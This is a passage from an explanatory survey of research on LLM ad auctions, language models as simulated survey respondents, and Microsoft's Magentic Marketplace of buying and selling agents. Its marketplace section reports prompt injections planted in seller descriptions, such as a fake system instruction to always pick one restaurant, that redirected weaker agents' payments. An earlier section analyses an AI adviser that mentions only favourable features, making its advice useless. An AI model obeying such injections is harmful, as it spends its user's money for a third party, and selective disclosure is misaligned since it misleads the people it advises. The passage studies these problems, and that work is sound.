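Suppose all the advertisers start from the same model and train it this way, each with its own rewards, while the auctioneer trains one joint model on the average of their rewards, weighted by their bids. Because rewards appear in the exponent, averaging them multiplies the probabilities, and the joint model is exactly the log-linear combination. The linear rule results if the auctioneer instead pools the advertisers' training texts in proportion to their bids and trains a model on the pool. Of the two rules, only the log-linear one, which corresponds to training on human feedback, fails the paper's incentive test.

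They also point out that developers who train on human feedback assume the raters report their preferences honestly, while an auctioneer has to expect bidders to misrepresent theirs if they would gain from it.

It is safer to assume that raters are honest when they have no stake in the result than when they disagree and care who wins. Suppose a developer asks two people how long a chatbot's answers should be and trains it to write the average. One wants 100 words and the other wants 300, so if both are honest, the chatbot will aim for 200. If the person who wants 300 says 500 instead, the average rises to 300. The airline exaggerated its preference in the same way when it submitted a model that always wrote "Fly".

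The token auction doesn't solve this problem. Its payments discourage false bids, but it assumes that each party states its preferences honestly. Ordinary human feedback has no bids and consists entirely of stated preferences. The payments would also be hard to apply to human feedback, because developers pay their raters instead of charging them. The assumption of honesty matters for other uses of the auction too. Duetting and Zuo suggest that a company's stakeholders could each send a language model to help write a joint report, with payments that needn't involve money. A department head would have a strong incentive to send a model that exaggerates.

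### Auctions for summaries, retrieved ads and positions

In their next designs, Google's researchers went back to selling clicks on whole ads, which advertisers already know how to value. In *Auctions with LLM Summaries* (2024), Dubey, Feng and colleagues, all at Google Research, proposed an auction for space in a written summary. One of them, Aranyak Mehta, had also co-written the founding paper on autobidding. The auction gives each ad a "prominence" rather than dealing with the text directly, and a language model then writes a summary to match.

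In the version they work out, prominence is an ad's share of a fixed number of words. Write *e* for an ad's bid times its expected click rate in its place on the list. If an ad's clicks grow with the square root of its share of the words, the total value of clicks is highest when

ad *i*'s share = *e*ᵢ² / Σ *e*ⱼ².

More generally, if clicks grow with an advertiser's share of the words to the power *β*, the exponent is 1/(1 − *β*) instead of 2. When *β* is smaller, the benefit of extra words diminishes faster, and the auction divides the words more evenly.

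In one example, three ads for someone who wants to learn golf share 60 words. They get 25, 20 and 15 words when their values are nearly equal, but 35, 25 and 0 when the third is worth much less than the others. The ad that gets no words is for children's lessons, which a parent might have been looking for.

The auction encourages truthful bidding only if a higher bid brings more prominence and more prominence brings more clicks. The second condition depends on the language model following its instructions, and on the platform predicting clicks correctly without having seen the text. Dubey and colleagues tested the auction on 1,000 invented queries, with ads written by Google's Gemini and randomly generated bids and click rates. It produced more value than either giving each ad equal space or showing full-length ads until the space ran out, especially when few words were available. They didn't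 measure clicks, but assumed that a summary gets more clicks the more it overlaps with the original ad, and the overlap depended mainly on the summary's length. The experiment therefore shows that the auction uses words well if clicks work roughly as they assumed.

Hajiaghayi, Lahaie and colleagues (2024) put ads into the answer itself in *Ad Auctions for LLMs via Retrieval Augmented Generation*. Sébastien Lahaie, one of the economists who founded Microsoft's New York lab, was by then at Google Research, and his three co-authors were at the University of Maryland. Their starting point is a common technique in which software looks up documents relevant to a question and gives them to the model before it writes. Here the software looks up ads. For each segment of the answer, such as a sentence, the auction works as follows:

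1. It multiplies each ad's relevance by its bid and by a random factor.
2. The ad with the highest score wins, and the model writes a segment that mentions it.
3. If the reader clicks, the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won.

The researchers chose the random factor so that an ad's chance of winning is proportional to its relevance times its bid. In their test, someone asks for books similar to *To Kill a Mockingbird*. BookHaven, with a relevance of 0.87 and a bid of 3, wins 54% of the time and pays an average of about 1.12 per click when it wins. EspressoEdge, which sells coffee, has a relevance of 0.26 and a bid of 2, but still wins 11% of the time.

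Always choosing BookHaven would give the highest total value, but the auction maximizes what Hajiaghayi and colleagues call logarithmic welfare, the sum over all ads of value × relevance × log(chance of winning). Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, every ad must have some chance of winning. The researchers describe this as a balance between efficiency and fairness. It is fair to advertisers, but it shows readers some ads that don't fit.

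Some of the answers read badly. When the auction sold each sentence separately, the model recommended the novel *The Help* and then connected its themes to the issues faced by users of BrainChips, a maker of computer chips. The researchers also tried choosing three ads at once and letting the model decide where to put them, and the model used the first sentence to recommend two books without any advertising. On average, this version's answers were slightly more similar to the answer without ads (0.715 compared with 0.700, on a scale from 0 to 1), but it earned 36% less than selling the sentences separately. If similarity is the right measure, that is a lot of revenue to give up for a small improvement. But the score probably understates how much an embarrassing sentence about computer chips matters to a reader.

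The third design, from *Position Auctions in AI-Generated Content* (Balseiro, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2025), is closest to the old search auctions. It inserts ads at chosen points in an answer. The paper has ten authors from Google Research, including Mirrokni, Paes Leme and Mehta, and appeared at the Web Conference in 2026. The platform estimates a separate click rate for every combination of ad and position, whereas models of search ads usually assume that a better position raises every ad's click rate by the same proportion. Separate estimates are needed because, in a text about keeping a pet healthy, a dog food ad may do well next to a sentence about food and badly next to one about vet visits.

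Ads also take clicks from each other, and Balseiro and colleagues study two models of this effect. Suppose one ad is worth $10 a click and another $1, and that each would get clicks from 20% of readers if it appeared alone. Showing only the $10 ad is worth $2 per reader.

| How people read | Clicks on the $10 ad | Clicks on the $1 ad | Value per reader with both ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| They compare all the ads and click on one at most | 16.7% | 16.7% | $1.83 |
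| They read in order and stop once they click, with the $10 ad first | 20% | 16% | $2.16 |

If readers compare all the ads, the auction should leave the cheaper one out, even though there is room for it. A fast method finds the best allocation in this case, and VCG payments then make truthful bidding the best strategy. The problem is harder if people read the ads in order. A fast algorithm guarantees at least roughly a quarter of the maximum value, but an advertiser might sometimes get fewer clicks by bidding more, so no payment rule can make truthful bidding the best strategy with this algorithm. An alternative avoids this problem, but its guarantee gets weaker as the number of positions grows.

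In the second model, the platform also chooses the order of the content, so who is advertising could affect whether a pet owner reads about food or vet visits first.

Welfare in this paper is the platform's revenue plus the advertisers' gains. Dubey and colleagues mention value to users as a goal, but their formal objective is also bids times clicks. People tend to click on ads that interest them, and a platform that annoys its users will eventually lose them. But a click on a misleading ad counts as much as a click on a useful one, and a reader who doesn't click counts for nothing, however much worse the ads have made the answer.

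### Designs that give unsponsored text a weight

Several papers from 2026 add the missing term, and none of them has an author at Google. Han and Dai (2026), statisticians at the University of California, Los Angeles, build on the retrieval auction in *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising*. They let an unsponsored source, such as a Wikipedia page, compete with the ads for each segment. An ad is only eligible if

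bid × relevance ≥ the value of the unsponsored text.

In effect, each ad faces a minimum price, which is higher the less relevant the ad is. In their main example, someone asks what to visit in Hawaii. The unsponsored text has a relevance of 0.80, and their formula 2 × 0.80^0.8 puts its value at about 1.67. The table shows the minimum bids that follow, and what they would be if the platform valued the unsponsored text half as much:

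| Advertiser | Relevance | Bid | Minimum bid | Minimum bid at half the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TropicStay | 0.67 | 3 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| SunWing | 0.62 | 3 | 2.70 | 1.35 |
| WanderBite | 0.61 | 2 | 2.74 | 1.37 |
| GridPower | 0.59 | 1 | 2.84 | 1.42 |
| NovaSkin | 0.49 | 2 | 3.41 | 1.71 |

Only TropicStay, which rents out lodging, and the airline SunWing qualify. The rule excludes NovaSkin's skincare ad, which the older retrieval auction had worked into an answer about Hawaii, and WanderBite, a restaurant guide that is almost as relevant as the airline but bids less. Both would qualify if the threshold were half as high. NovaSkin could also qualify by bidding 3.50, so the rule keeps out irrelevant ads only when their bids are also low.

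Han and Dai report that their auctions earn more than the older ones and produce answers closer to the ad-free version. The revenue figures are per ad, however, and their auctions show fewer ads. Multiplying by the average number of ads changes the comparison:

| Version | Revenue per ad, new / old | Ads per answer, new / old | Approximate total, new / old |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ad per sentence, repeats allowed | 1.64 / 1.13 | 2.15 / 3 | 3.53 / 3.39 |
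| One ad per sentence, no repeats | 1.63 / 1.06 | 1.67 / 3 | 2.72 / 3.18 |
| All ads chosen together | 1.07 / 0.88 | 2 / 3 | 2.14 / 2.64 |

In two of the three versions, the platform gives up about 15% to 20% of its revenue for better answers, which may be worthwhile. The quality score also treats the answer without ads as the best one, so an ad that tells the traveller about a cheaper flight lowers the score.

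Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) add the reader's satisfaction directly to the advertisers' values in *Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models*. In their example of a food-court chatbot, the platform sets how strongly each restaurant may influence the answers. At a low setting, someone who wants spicy food hears about a Thai restaurant and a Sichuan one. At a high setting, the chatbot calls the Thai restaurant the best choice and says that skipping its curry would be a mistake, which may please the restaurant but probably not the customer.

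Liu and colleagues avoid the problem of valuing single tokens by scoring complete answers with language models trained to imitate each advertiser and the typical user. They also expect advertisers to misreport their preferences, and use VCG payments to discourage this. Generating and scoring enough answers to compare all the settings is expensive, so they judge many settings on the answers' opening words alone. The platform keeps the winning setting for the next hour or day.

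*LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (Yun, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes finding the units inside a language model that are most active in producing a brand's name, and selling advertisers the right to have some of them amplified. The platform sets prices to maximize its revenue plus a weighted score for the quality of the answer, which another language model estimates. Yun, Xu and colleagues like this approach because the text still reads naturally, but that would also make it hard for a reader to notice that anyone had paid, and there is no separate ad to label.

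*Diffusion Based Auctions for Multi-Winner Banner Ads* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) extended the idea of a joint ad to pictures. Each advertiser describes the image it wants, and an image generator blends the descriptions according to the bids. In one example, the image shows a person with a Louis Vuitton bag and Nike shoes walking down a city street past an H&M store. The auction generates several candidate images and picks the one with the highest total value. A "dummy bidder" with its own description and weight represents what the platform wants in the picture.

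The main model treats the descriptions as public, much as the token auction treats the language models. Sun and colleagues also consider advertisers who misstate their descriptions, and say that VCG-style payments discourage this. Under these payments, telling the truth is only approximately an advertiser's best strategy, because the auction compares a handful of images rather than every possible one. In their experiments, the gain from lying shrank as they generated more candidate images.

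Google's designs may leave out the reader because of the company's interest in ad revenue, but the standard theory of search auctions that its researchers learned also measures welfare without counting the searcher. Later researchers could learn from the earlier papers' faults, but this only partly explains the difference. Han and Dai credit Soumalias and colleagues with a 2024 design that already penalized answers for straying from an ad-free model, though it needed more computation as the number of advertisers grew.

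Adding a term for the reader also leaves open how large that term should be. Han and Dai set the value of unsponsored text by hand and suggest that platforms could learn it from user behavior. Liu and colleagues rely on a model of the user, which people would check from time to time. In both cases the platform decides how much weight to give the reader, and it earns more from advertisers in the short run if it gives the reader less.

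## 2022–2025: Microsoft's economists turn to language models

Researchers at Microsoft began by using language models as stand-ins for people, while Google's auction researchers worked out how to sell influence over a model's text. Economists and psychologists learn how people behave from surveys and experiments, which are expensive and can take months. A model trained on huge amounts of human writing might give roughly the answers people would, in a few hours.

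### Simulated people

In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022), Gati Aher, Rosa Arriaga and Adam Kalai used language models to simulate participants in four classic experiments. Kalai was at Microsoft Research, and Aher and Arriaga worked at universities.

One experiment used the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to split $10 with a responder. If the responder rejects the offer, neither player gets anything. People often reject unfair offers, even though they would make more money by accepting any offer above zero. The researchers gave each model a description of the game that ended with words like "Ms. Huang decides to", and recorded the probabilities of "accept" and "reject". To simulate a crowd instead of one typical person, they used 10,000 pairs of names, made from two titles and 500 surnames from five racial groups. They settled the wording of their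 prompts before looking at the results, checking only how often the models gave a usable answer, so that they couldn't adjust the prompts to get the results they wanted.

The largest of the five models they used came close to human behaviour. Its simulated responders nearly always accepted half the money or more, and rarely accepted $1 or nothing. With the smallest model, the size of the offer made no difference to whether responders accepted. The largest model's responses also varied with the names. Simulated men accepted $2 from a woman 60% of the time, but simulated women accepted $2 from a man only 20% of the time. Studies of people have had mixed results on such gender differences, so this result may reflect what people write about men and women more than how men and women behave.

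In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, 26 of 40 people (65%) followed orders to give a stranger what they thought were electric shocks, up to the highest voltage. In the simulation, 75 of 100 did. With only 40 people in the original, the difference could easily be chance. The models' training data almost certainly included descriptions of Milgram's experiment, so the researchers also wrote an obedience scenario of their own. The third experiment, on grammatical sentences that people tend to misread, also produced results similar to those from humans.

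The fourth experiment, on the wisdom of crowds, did not reproduce the human result. When many people guess a number, such as an ox's weight, most of them are wrong but the middle guess is often very close. Aher and colleagues put ten general-knowledge questions to their simulated crowds. With the newer models, most of the simulated people correctly gave aluminium's melting point as exactly 660°C, and the majority of one model's crowd got all ten answers exactly right. The researchers called this a "hyper-accuracy distortion" and suspected that it came from training models to be truthful. In another example, they asked GPT-4 for a story about a five-year-old who wonders how long it would take to drive to the moon, and the girl calculated that it would take 3,982 hours, or 166 days.

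### Toothpaste and laptops

Companies pay for surveys to find out what customers would spend on a new feature. James Brand and Donald Ngwe, of the chief economist's office at Microsoft, and Ayelet Israeli of Harvard Business School had language models fill in such surveys. They first posted their results in March 2023. Their paper *Using LLMs for Market Research* (2025) describes a pilot and a larger set of studies.

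The method, conjoint analysis, infers what a feature is worth from a shopper's choices instead of asking directly. The shopper repeatedly chooses between two products or buys neither, and the researcher looks for the scores that best explain the choices. If fluoride adds *a* to a toothpaste's score and each extra dollar subtracts *b*, then fluoride is worth *a*/*b* dollars, the price rise that would cancel out its appeal. In the pilot, GPT's choices gave 1.647/0.484, or $3.40, close to the $3.27 that Fong and colleagues had found in an earlier survey of people. The estimates for removing aluminium from deodorant were further apart, at $0.91 for GPT and $1.97 for people.

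The larger studies, in 2024, used a newer model and five new surveys of about 300 people each. Some estimates were reasonable, such as the value of a laptop's memory and storage. But the model's choices now implied that fluoride was worth $8.20, compared with $2.60 for people. They also implied that shoppers would pay extra for pancake-flavoured toothpaste, while people would have wanted a discount of about $7, more than any tube in the survey cost. The estimated value of a projector built into a laptop was about $1,074, over three times what people would pay. Unlike people's choices, the model's also ranked Apple's MacBook below Microsoft's Surface.

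Fine-tuning the model (training it further) on answers from an earlier human survey fixed some of these problems. After training on ordinary toothpaste flavours, the model's choices showed a dislike of pancake flavour, though one worth only $2.40. Its estimate for the projector also fell to about the human level. But training on laptops made most of the estimates for tablets worse.

The model was worst at telling groups of customers apart. When the researchers specified a household income, it produced something like a caricature of rich and poor shoppers:

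| Household income | Value of 1 GB of laptop memory: people / GPT | Chose to buy nothing: people / GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | $17.80 / −$4.40 | 49% / 95% |
| Over $150,000 | $19.40 / $99.60 | 47% / 34% |

Brand and colleagues became more cautious over time. In their October 2025 abstract, they called the estimates "realistic and comparable" to those from human studies. In the version they posted in April 2026, they called the estimates "often inaccurate and in some cases wrong-signed" and described language models as a supplement to human surveys, not a substitute.

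### How the stand-ins did in later tests

Other researchers reached similar conclusions with far more data. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews dozens of comparisons between models and people. In the largest, Cui and colleagues reran 156 published experiments with language models and reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. But the models also showed significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where humans had shown none. The figures vary by model, but if both held for the same one, a significant result from it would be almost no evidence that an effect exists. If a company used that model to test 100 ideas, 20 of which worked, it would get about 16 correct positives and 66 false ones.

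Giving a language model detailed information about a person may only modestly improve its predictions of that person's answers. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins" of real people from their answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the twins' answers with the people's in 19 new studies. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the twins scored 0.748, a model given only 14 demographic facts about each person scored 0.746, and random answers scored 0.629. The correlation across people between a person's answer and the twin's was weak, averaging about 0.20, compared with 0.145 from demographics alone.

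Hyper-accuracy has persisted as models have improved. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, had models take a Norwegian reading test as ten-year-olds. Real pupils got 69% of the answers right, GPT-5.4 got 97% and Gemini 3.7 Flash got 98.5%, although the prompt said the student might make mistakes. Random guessing matched the spread of the pupils' scores better than any of the models. Limiting how much of the text a model could use when answering brought the scores closer to the children's. Models are also too rational in economic decisions. According to *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025), they drift towards maximizing profit, while people's choices are noisier and more varied.

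Hullman and colleagues recommend using people's responses to correct the model's estimates. Suppose a company surveys 200 people and also simulates the same people with the model. If the model's average is $2 too high, the company can subtract $2 from the model's average over thousands of other simulated customers. With suitable assumptions this removes the bias, but it doesn't save much money if the model predicts individuals badly.

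All of these are faults if the aim is to learn about people, but they would be useful for sellers to know about if the model were doing the shopping itself. For example, Brand and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured 13-inch laptop screens over both smaller and larger ones, which would matter to a laptop maker if such models started placing orders.

### The AI as a hired adviser

Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, who all worked at Microsoft Research, propose in *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (2024) that economists treat AI as a participant with its own information, actions and preferences. Economists had usually treated it as a tool that makes work cheaper or information better. The paper uses "preferences" only to mean that training makes a model act as if it were maximizing something, which might not be what its user wants.

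In their model, each person in a game can consult an AI before acting. The person's payoff is

*u*(everyone's actions, state of the world) − cost of the conversation,

and the AI's payoff is

*v*(transcript of the conversation, state of the world).

The basic situation, a client with a better-informed adviser, comes from principal-agent theory. The client's remedies in that theory include limiting the adviser's options, committing in advance to how to use the advice, and paying for results.

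An AI differs from a hired consultant in ways that weaken these remedies. A consultant may want the whole project to succeed because it would look good on a résumé. The AI in this model never learns how the project turned out, so its payoff can depend only on what it and the user wrote to each other. The user also cannot motivate it with money, so whoever trains it has to build in the incentives beforehand. The user does have one protection, which is that they can ignore the AI's advice.

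Their best example shows how an AI that never lies can still be useless. A shopper can buy a product with two features, each equally likely to be good or bad. The product is worth 2 if both are good and −1 otherwise, and not buying is worth 0. The AI knows both features but can mention only one. Its training rewards advice that seems helpful at the time, measured by how much the revealed fact, taken at face value, improves the shopper's prospects.

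1. Without advice, the product is worth ¼ × 2 − ¾ × 1 = −0.25 on average, so the shopper doesn't buy it.
2. News of a bad feature doesn't change the decision, so it earns the AI nothing. News of a good one raises the product's apparent value to ½ × 2 − ½ × 1 = 0.5, so it earns the AI 0.5.
3. The AI therefore mentions a good feature whenever there is one, which is in three of the four equally likely cases.
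4. In only one of those three cases are both features good. A shopper who hears good news and understands the AI's habits values the product at ⅓ × 2 − ⅔ × 1 = 0.

The shopper might as well not have asked. The advice would be valuable if the AI chose what to mention differently:

| What the AI mentions | Average gain to a shopper who knows the rule |
|---|---|
| A good feature, if there is one | 0 |
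| A feature picked at random | 0.25 |
| A bad feature, if there is one | 0.50 |

Giving the AI more information wouldn't help, because it already has all the relevant information. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that developers could instead ask users how satisfied they are after acting on the advice. That would take longer than collecting a rating at the end of a chat, and users might blame the AI for bad luck.

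The essay also gives an example in which users misstate what they want. An AI trained to avoid humour in emails may write a funny one only for users who say they want humour very much, so users learn to exaggerate. A user who doesn't know that the AI could write an email both professional and fairly funny may exaggerate too much and not get that email.

The assumption that the AI has no stake in what the user finally does is less realistic. It excludes an agent whose maker earns a commission on the sale, as in the example of the flight to Lisbon. Letting the AI's payoff depend on which product it recommends could partly fix this, since recommendations are in the transcript. The interesting question would then be why the maker chose that payoff, but the essay leaves the companies that supply AI agents to future work.

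### The argument of "The Agentic Economy"

A year later, all three wrote *The Agentic Economy* with seven colleagues. *Communications of the ACM* published a revised version in February 2026. In the 2024 essay, an AI talks only to its own user, while in this paper assistant agents and service agents also talk to each other and do business. The paper has no formal model or data, so its argument depends on how plausible its premises are.

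The first premise is that the effort of communicating limits markets. Rothschild and colleagues give the example of a taxpayer who stays with a mediocre tax preparer because she would have to explain her finances again to a new one. Online forms and phone menus save businesses time, but often just shift the work to the customer.

This is surely true of some markets, but communication is only one of the obstacles to switching. The taxpayer may also worry that a new preparer will be careless, and describing her finances faster won't tell her whether that's so. The history of the internet is another reason for doubt. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) recall in *The Coasean Singularity* that many economists expected online shopping to eliminate price differences between sellers because it made comparing prices so easy. It mostly didn't. Sellers made comparison harder, and when products differ,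 easier search can even raise prices by matching people with the products they especially like.

The second premise is that agents on both sides would bring these costs down. Rothschild and colleagues think today's agents fall short because few are built to deal with other agents. A shop's chatbot waits for a human to visit. A general-purpose agent can click through websites for its user, but it can request only what their forms allow. Such an agent is little help when a caterer handles unusual requests by phone. If the caterer had a service agent, the two agents could work out the menu.

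They expect large changes to follow. An assistant that can contact thousands of businesses doesn't need Amazon or Expedia to standardize communication with them, so such platforms might lose power. Human attention, which advertisers now compete for, would matter less, and honest customer feedback would matter more. Agents could also handle payments too small to be worth a person's trouble, such as a few cents for one part of a news article.

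Shahidi and colleagues, who thank Rothschild for comments, share much of this optimism. They think agents could help most where companies profit from customers' mistakes, such as choosing the wrong phone contract for how much they call. But they warn of congestion. Once an agent can write a tailored job application for almost nothing, applicants send more of them, and employers have more trouble finding the right person. Many firms already report several times as many applications as in earlier years.

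Immorlica and colleagues showed in 2024 that making communication easier can hurt even the people who send the messages. In their example, a professor recommends students, half of them strong and half typical. An employer gains 1 by hiring a strong student and loses 2 by hiring a typical one. The professor gains 10 when a strong student gets the job and 6 when a typical one does, but writing a strong letter takes effort that lowers the professor's payoff by 4.

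If the employer hired everyone with a strong letter, the professor would write one for every student, and the letters would mean nothing. In the equilibrium where letters do carry information, the employer hires after a strong letter with a probability *p* just low enough that a letter for a typical student isn't worth the effort:

6*p* = cost of the letter.

With a cost of 4, *p* is 2/3, and the professor's average gain is ½ × (10 × 2/3 − 4) = 4/3. If an AI cuts the cost to 1, *p* falls to 1/6 and the gain falls to ½ × (10 × 1/6 − 1) = 1/3. In this example the professor's gain is always a third of the letter's cost, so the professor would gain nothing from a letter that cost nothing. The professor would like to promise not to use the AI, but the employer has no reason to believe that promise.

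The harm arises only where effort made a message credible, as with cover letters and personal recommendations. It doesn't arise when the taxpayer's agent passes on facts about her income, because nobody judges those facts by the effort of explaining them. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond to the harm by bringing back a cost, for instance by charging for each post.

Another objection to the second premise is that agents might be manipulated. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to resist much of the advertising and website design that sways people, but note that businesses have already begun to tailor content to language models. A trick that works on one copy of a model would probably work on every copy, so sellers would have a strong reason to look for such tricks. Microsoft's researchers later tested agents against some forms of manipulation in a simulated market.

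### Open and closed platforms

The third premise is that the gains depend on whom the agents may talk to. Rothschild and colleagues distinguish "unscripted" communication, in which agents can discuss anything, from "unrestricted" communication, in which they can deal with anyone. Better models and shared technical standards make unscripted communication possible, but unrestricted communication depends on companies, because the owner of one agent's platform might not allow it to do business with another agent, even if the two understand each other perfectly.

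One extreme is "agentic walled gardens", which work like app stores. One company provides the assistants, decides which businesses they can reach, and may charge for access. Meta took a step in this direction in March 2025 by giving businesses free service agents that only people on its own platforms could use. The authors list Microsoft, their own employer, among the companies well placed to build a walled garden. The other extreme is a "web of agents", in which any assistant can contact any business, just as any browser can open any website.

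The paper presents the open web as more promising for competition and new products, but acknowledges that walled gardens have advantages. A walled garden's owner can keep out fraudsters, check quality and compensate users when an agent makes a mistake. An open web would need other ways to do these things, and many companies and governments would have to agree on them.

Consumers might also choose the closed version for good reasons. Shahidi and colleagues compare "bring-your-own" agents, which a user takes from site to site, with "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its visitors. A bowling-shoe agent is easy to set up and can use the platform's private data, so it may work better there. It may also steer the user towards whatever earns the platform most. A platform that wants people to use its own agent can slow down or block the ones they bring.

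An open web could have gatekeepers too. An assistant needs some kind of search engine to find the right service agents among millions. Rothschild and colleagues think that if a few such search services dominate, businesses will very likely pay for a better ranking. This would be much like search advertising, except that software would read the results instead of a person. Businesses will also want proof that an agent represents a real customer, which gives power to whoever issues the proof. Shahidi and colleagues point out that if successful agents need their maker's own large model, the market for agents will be about as concentrated as the market for models. Users would then have only a few companies to get agents from, even if they could take those agents to any shop on the web.

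## 2025: Microsoft's simulated market of buying and selling agents

*The Agentic Economy* predicted large changes once customers' AI agents start dealing with businesses' AI agents, but it had no data. Eight of its ten authors then joined a larger team that built a simulated market for such agents. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) published the design and first results in *Magentic Marketplace* that October, five months after *The Agentic Economy*.

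Researchers from two parts of Microsoft Research worked on the project. Gagan Bansal, the first author, and Saleema Amershi, the principal investigator, worked at AI Frontiers, the lab that built software for agents. Brendan Lucier and Markus Mobius of the Economics and Computation group were among the eleven core contributors. Immorlica, Rothschild and Slivkins had smaller roles.

### How the market works

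A central server runs the market, much as Amazon runs its own, and any assistant agent can contact any business. Agents have five actions:

- **Search:** an assistant looks for businesses and gets back names and descriptions.
- **Text message:** either side asks or answers a question.
- **Order proposal:** a business's agent offers specific items at specific prices.
- **Payment:** an assistant accepts a proposal and pays for it.
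- **Receive:** either side checks for new messages.

Agents query the server for available actions, so researchers can add refunds or reviews later without rebuilding the agents. Google launched its own standards that year for agents to communicate with and pay each other.

The customers and businesses are invented. Software drew one to three dishes and one or two amenities for each customer, then generated Mexican restaurants that serve those dishes. Only some of these restaurants have the amenities the customer wants. A second dataset replaces the restaurants with contractors, and the amenities with features such as a background-checked crew. The small market has 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the medium one has 100 customers and 300 businesses. The researchers ran every experiment five times.

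One of the customers, Alice Babel, wants a plate of crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. Her assistant knows this, and it knows what the dish usually costs. It doesn't know which restaurants have live music or what each one charges, so it has to ask. Its instructions are to find the cheapest restaurant that meets all her requirements. The researchers score the result with

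utility = value × fit − price.

Fit is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. Value is twice the average price of the dishes. Suppose flautas cost $11 on average, which makes their value $22, and three restaurants serve them:

| Restaurant | Price | Has both amenities | Alice's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | Yes | $12 |
| B | $8 | No | −$8 |
| C | $12 | Yes | $10 |

If she buys nothing, her utility is zero. Consumer welfare is the sum of these utilities over all completed purchases.

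Bansal and colleagues compared the assistants with three simple shoppers, each of whom lacks some information. In the example, a shopper who sees only the menus and picks at random gets $4.67 on average. One who buys the cheapest flautas without asking about amenities loses $8. One who knows the amenities but not the prices picks A or C and averages $11. The best possible result is $12. Most of the welfare in this example therefore comes from checking the amenities, and comparing prices adds only a dollar. An assistant could score close to the optimum even if it compares prices poorly.

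### Good search and too many results

In the more realistic version of the first experiment, the assistant wrote its own search query and got back pages of ten businesses whose menus matched it. The proprietary models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash, did better than the two shoppers who ignore amenities, but not better than the shopper who knows each business's amenities.

In the other version, the researchers gave each assistant the three best matches. GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash then came very close to the optimum and beat all three simple shoppers. The two models still had to ask the restaurants about prices and amenities, so they could evidently hold a useful conversation with a seller. Their trouble in the realistic version came largely from search. Microsoft's blog post announcing the study, *Magentic Marketplace*, describes GPT-5 as nearly optimal even with realistic search.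 According to the paper's abstract, models reach that level only under ideal conditions.

Open models varied more. OpenAI's fairly small GPT-OSS-20b did better than GPT-4o in the restaurant market. Alibaba's Qwen3-14b sometimes stopped before paying, bought too much, or criticized its own wrong actions while carrying them out.

The second experiment raised the number of search results from 3 to 100. One might expect an assistant with more restaurants to choose from to find a better one, but welfare fell for every model. The table combines the approximate welfare levels that Microsoft gave for the medium restaurant market, where the optimum was about $2,200, with the paper's percentages where it has them:

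| Model | Welfare with 3 results | Welfare with 100 results | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | $1,550 | $1,450 | 4.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | $1,850 | $1,700 | about 8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | $1,700 | $1,350 | about 20% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | $2,000 | $1,100 | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | $1,800 | $600 | 65.4% |

The levels are rounded, so they don't match the percentages exactly. For GPT-5 with 100 results, the blog post gives $1,400 in its text but shows about $1,100 in its chart, which agrees with the paper's 44%.

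GPT-5 went from the best of the five models to the second worst. The researchers had set it to do as little reasoning as possible, so the result may be weak evidence of how it would shop if it reasoned more.

Most of the models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw. Gemini-2.5-Flash contacted all of them, exchanging more than 100 messages per customer, but its welfare still fell. Claude Sonnet 4 often contacted restaurants that didn't serve what the customer wanted.

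Bansal and colleagues call this a paradox of choice, after the idea that people choose worse when they have too many options. They suspect that an assistant that talks to many unsuitable restaurants fills its working memory with irrelevant text and is also more likely to get a bad offer early, which it then accepts. They didn't test these explanations separately. The extra results can't have forced any assistant to choose badly, because it could have ignored everything after the third one. The market could also show fewer results, but that would give more power to whoever decides which ones to show.

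### Fake awards and hidden instructions

For the third experiment, the researchers wrote dishonest descriptions for some of the businesses. They tried five kinds of manipulation and compared them with an honest description:

- fake credentials, such as a James Beard Award nomination
- fake reviews and claims of 50,000 satisfied customers
- warnings of food poisoning at nearby restaurants
- a basic prompt injection, which is text that poses as an instruction to the model reading it
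- a stronger injection, which announced an emergency and said that one competitor had an *E. coli* outbreak and the FBI was investigating the others

In the basic prompt injection, the restaurant's description contained text made to look like the end of the description, followed by a fake "system instruction" that told customers' agents to always choose a restaurant called Poblano Palate. This can work because a language model receives its real instructions and the description as one stream of text.

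Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all five manipulation tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash resisted most of them, though the stronger injection won some of Gemini's orders in the restaurant market. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20b and the small Qwen3-4b did much worse, and injections often redirected all their payments to the dishonest business. Fake credentials and reviews also swayed GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b.

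Ignoring a fake award is easier in this simulation than in real life because the utility formula has no term for food quality. An assistant loses nothing by ignoring all awards, including real ones. An assistant for someone who cares about the food would have to work out which awards to believe. None of the five manipulations has a restaurant falsely claim to have live music, although under this formula that lie would turn a $12 gain into a $10 loss.

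In late 2025 the researchers had to write the manipulative text themselves, but newer selling agents often rewrite their own descriptions. *Toolflation* (2026) describes 20 markets, run in September 2026, in which agents sold software tools to other agents. In 760 turns each, Grok 4.6 changed its description every time and Claude Opus 5 did so 98% of the time. The lowest rate was Gemini 3.8 Flash's, at 77%. The markets rejected 1,635 of Claude Opus 5's submissions for their length. A rewritten description isn't necessarily dishonest, but sellers like these could try far more wordings than the five in Microsoft's test and keep whichever sold best.

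### Taking the first offer

In the last experiment, the researchers first varied where three identical businesses appeared in the search results. The leading models chose each position about equally often, while Qwen3-4b picked the last one listed 57% of the time for restaurants and 67% for contractors.

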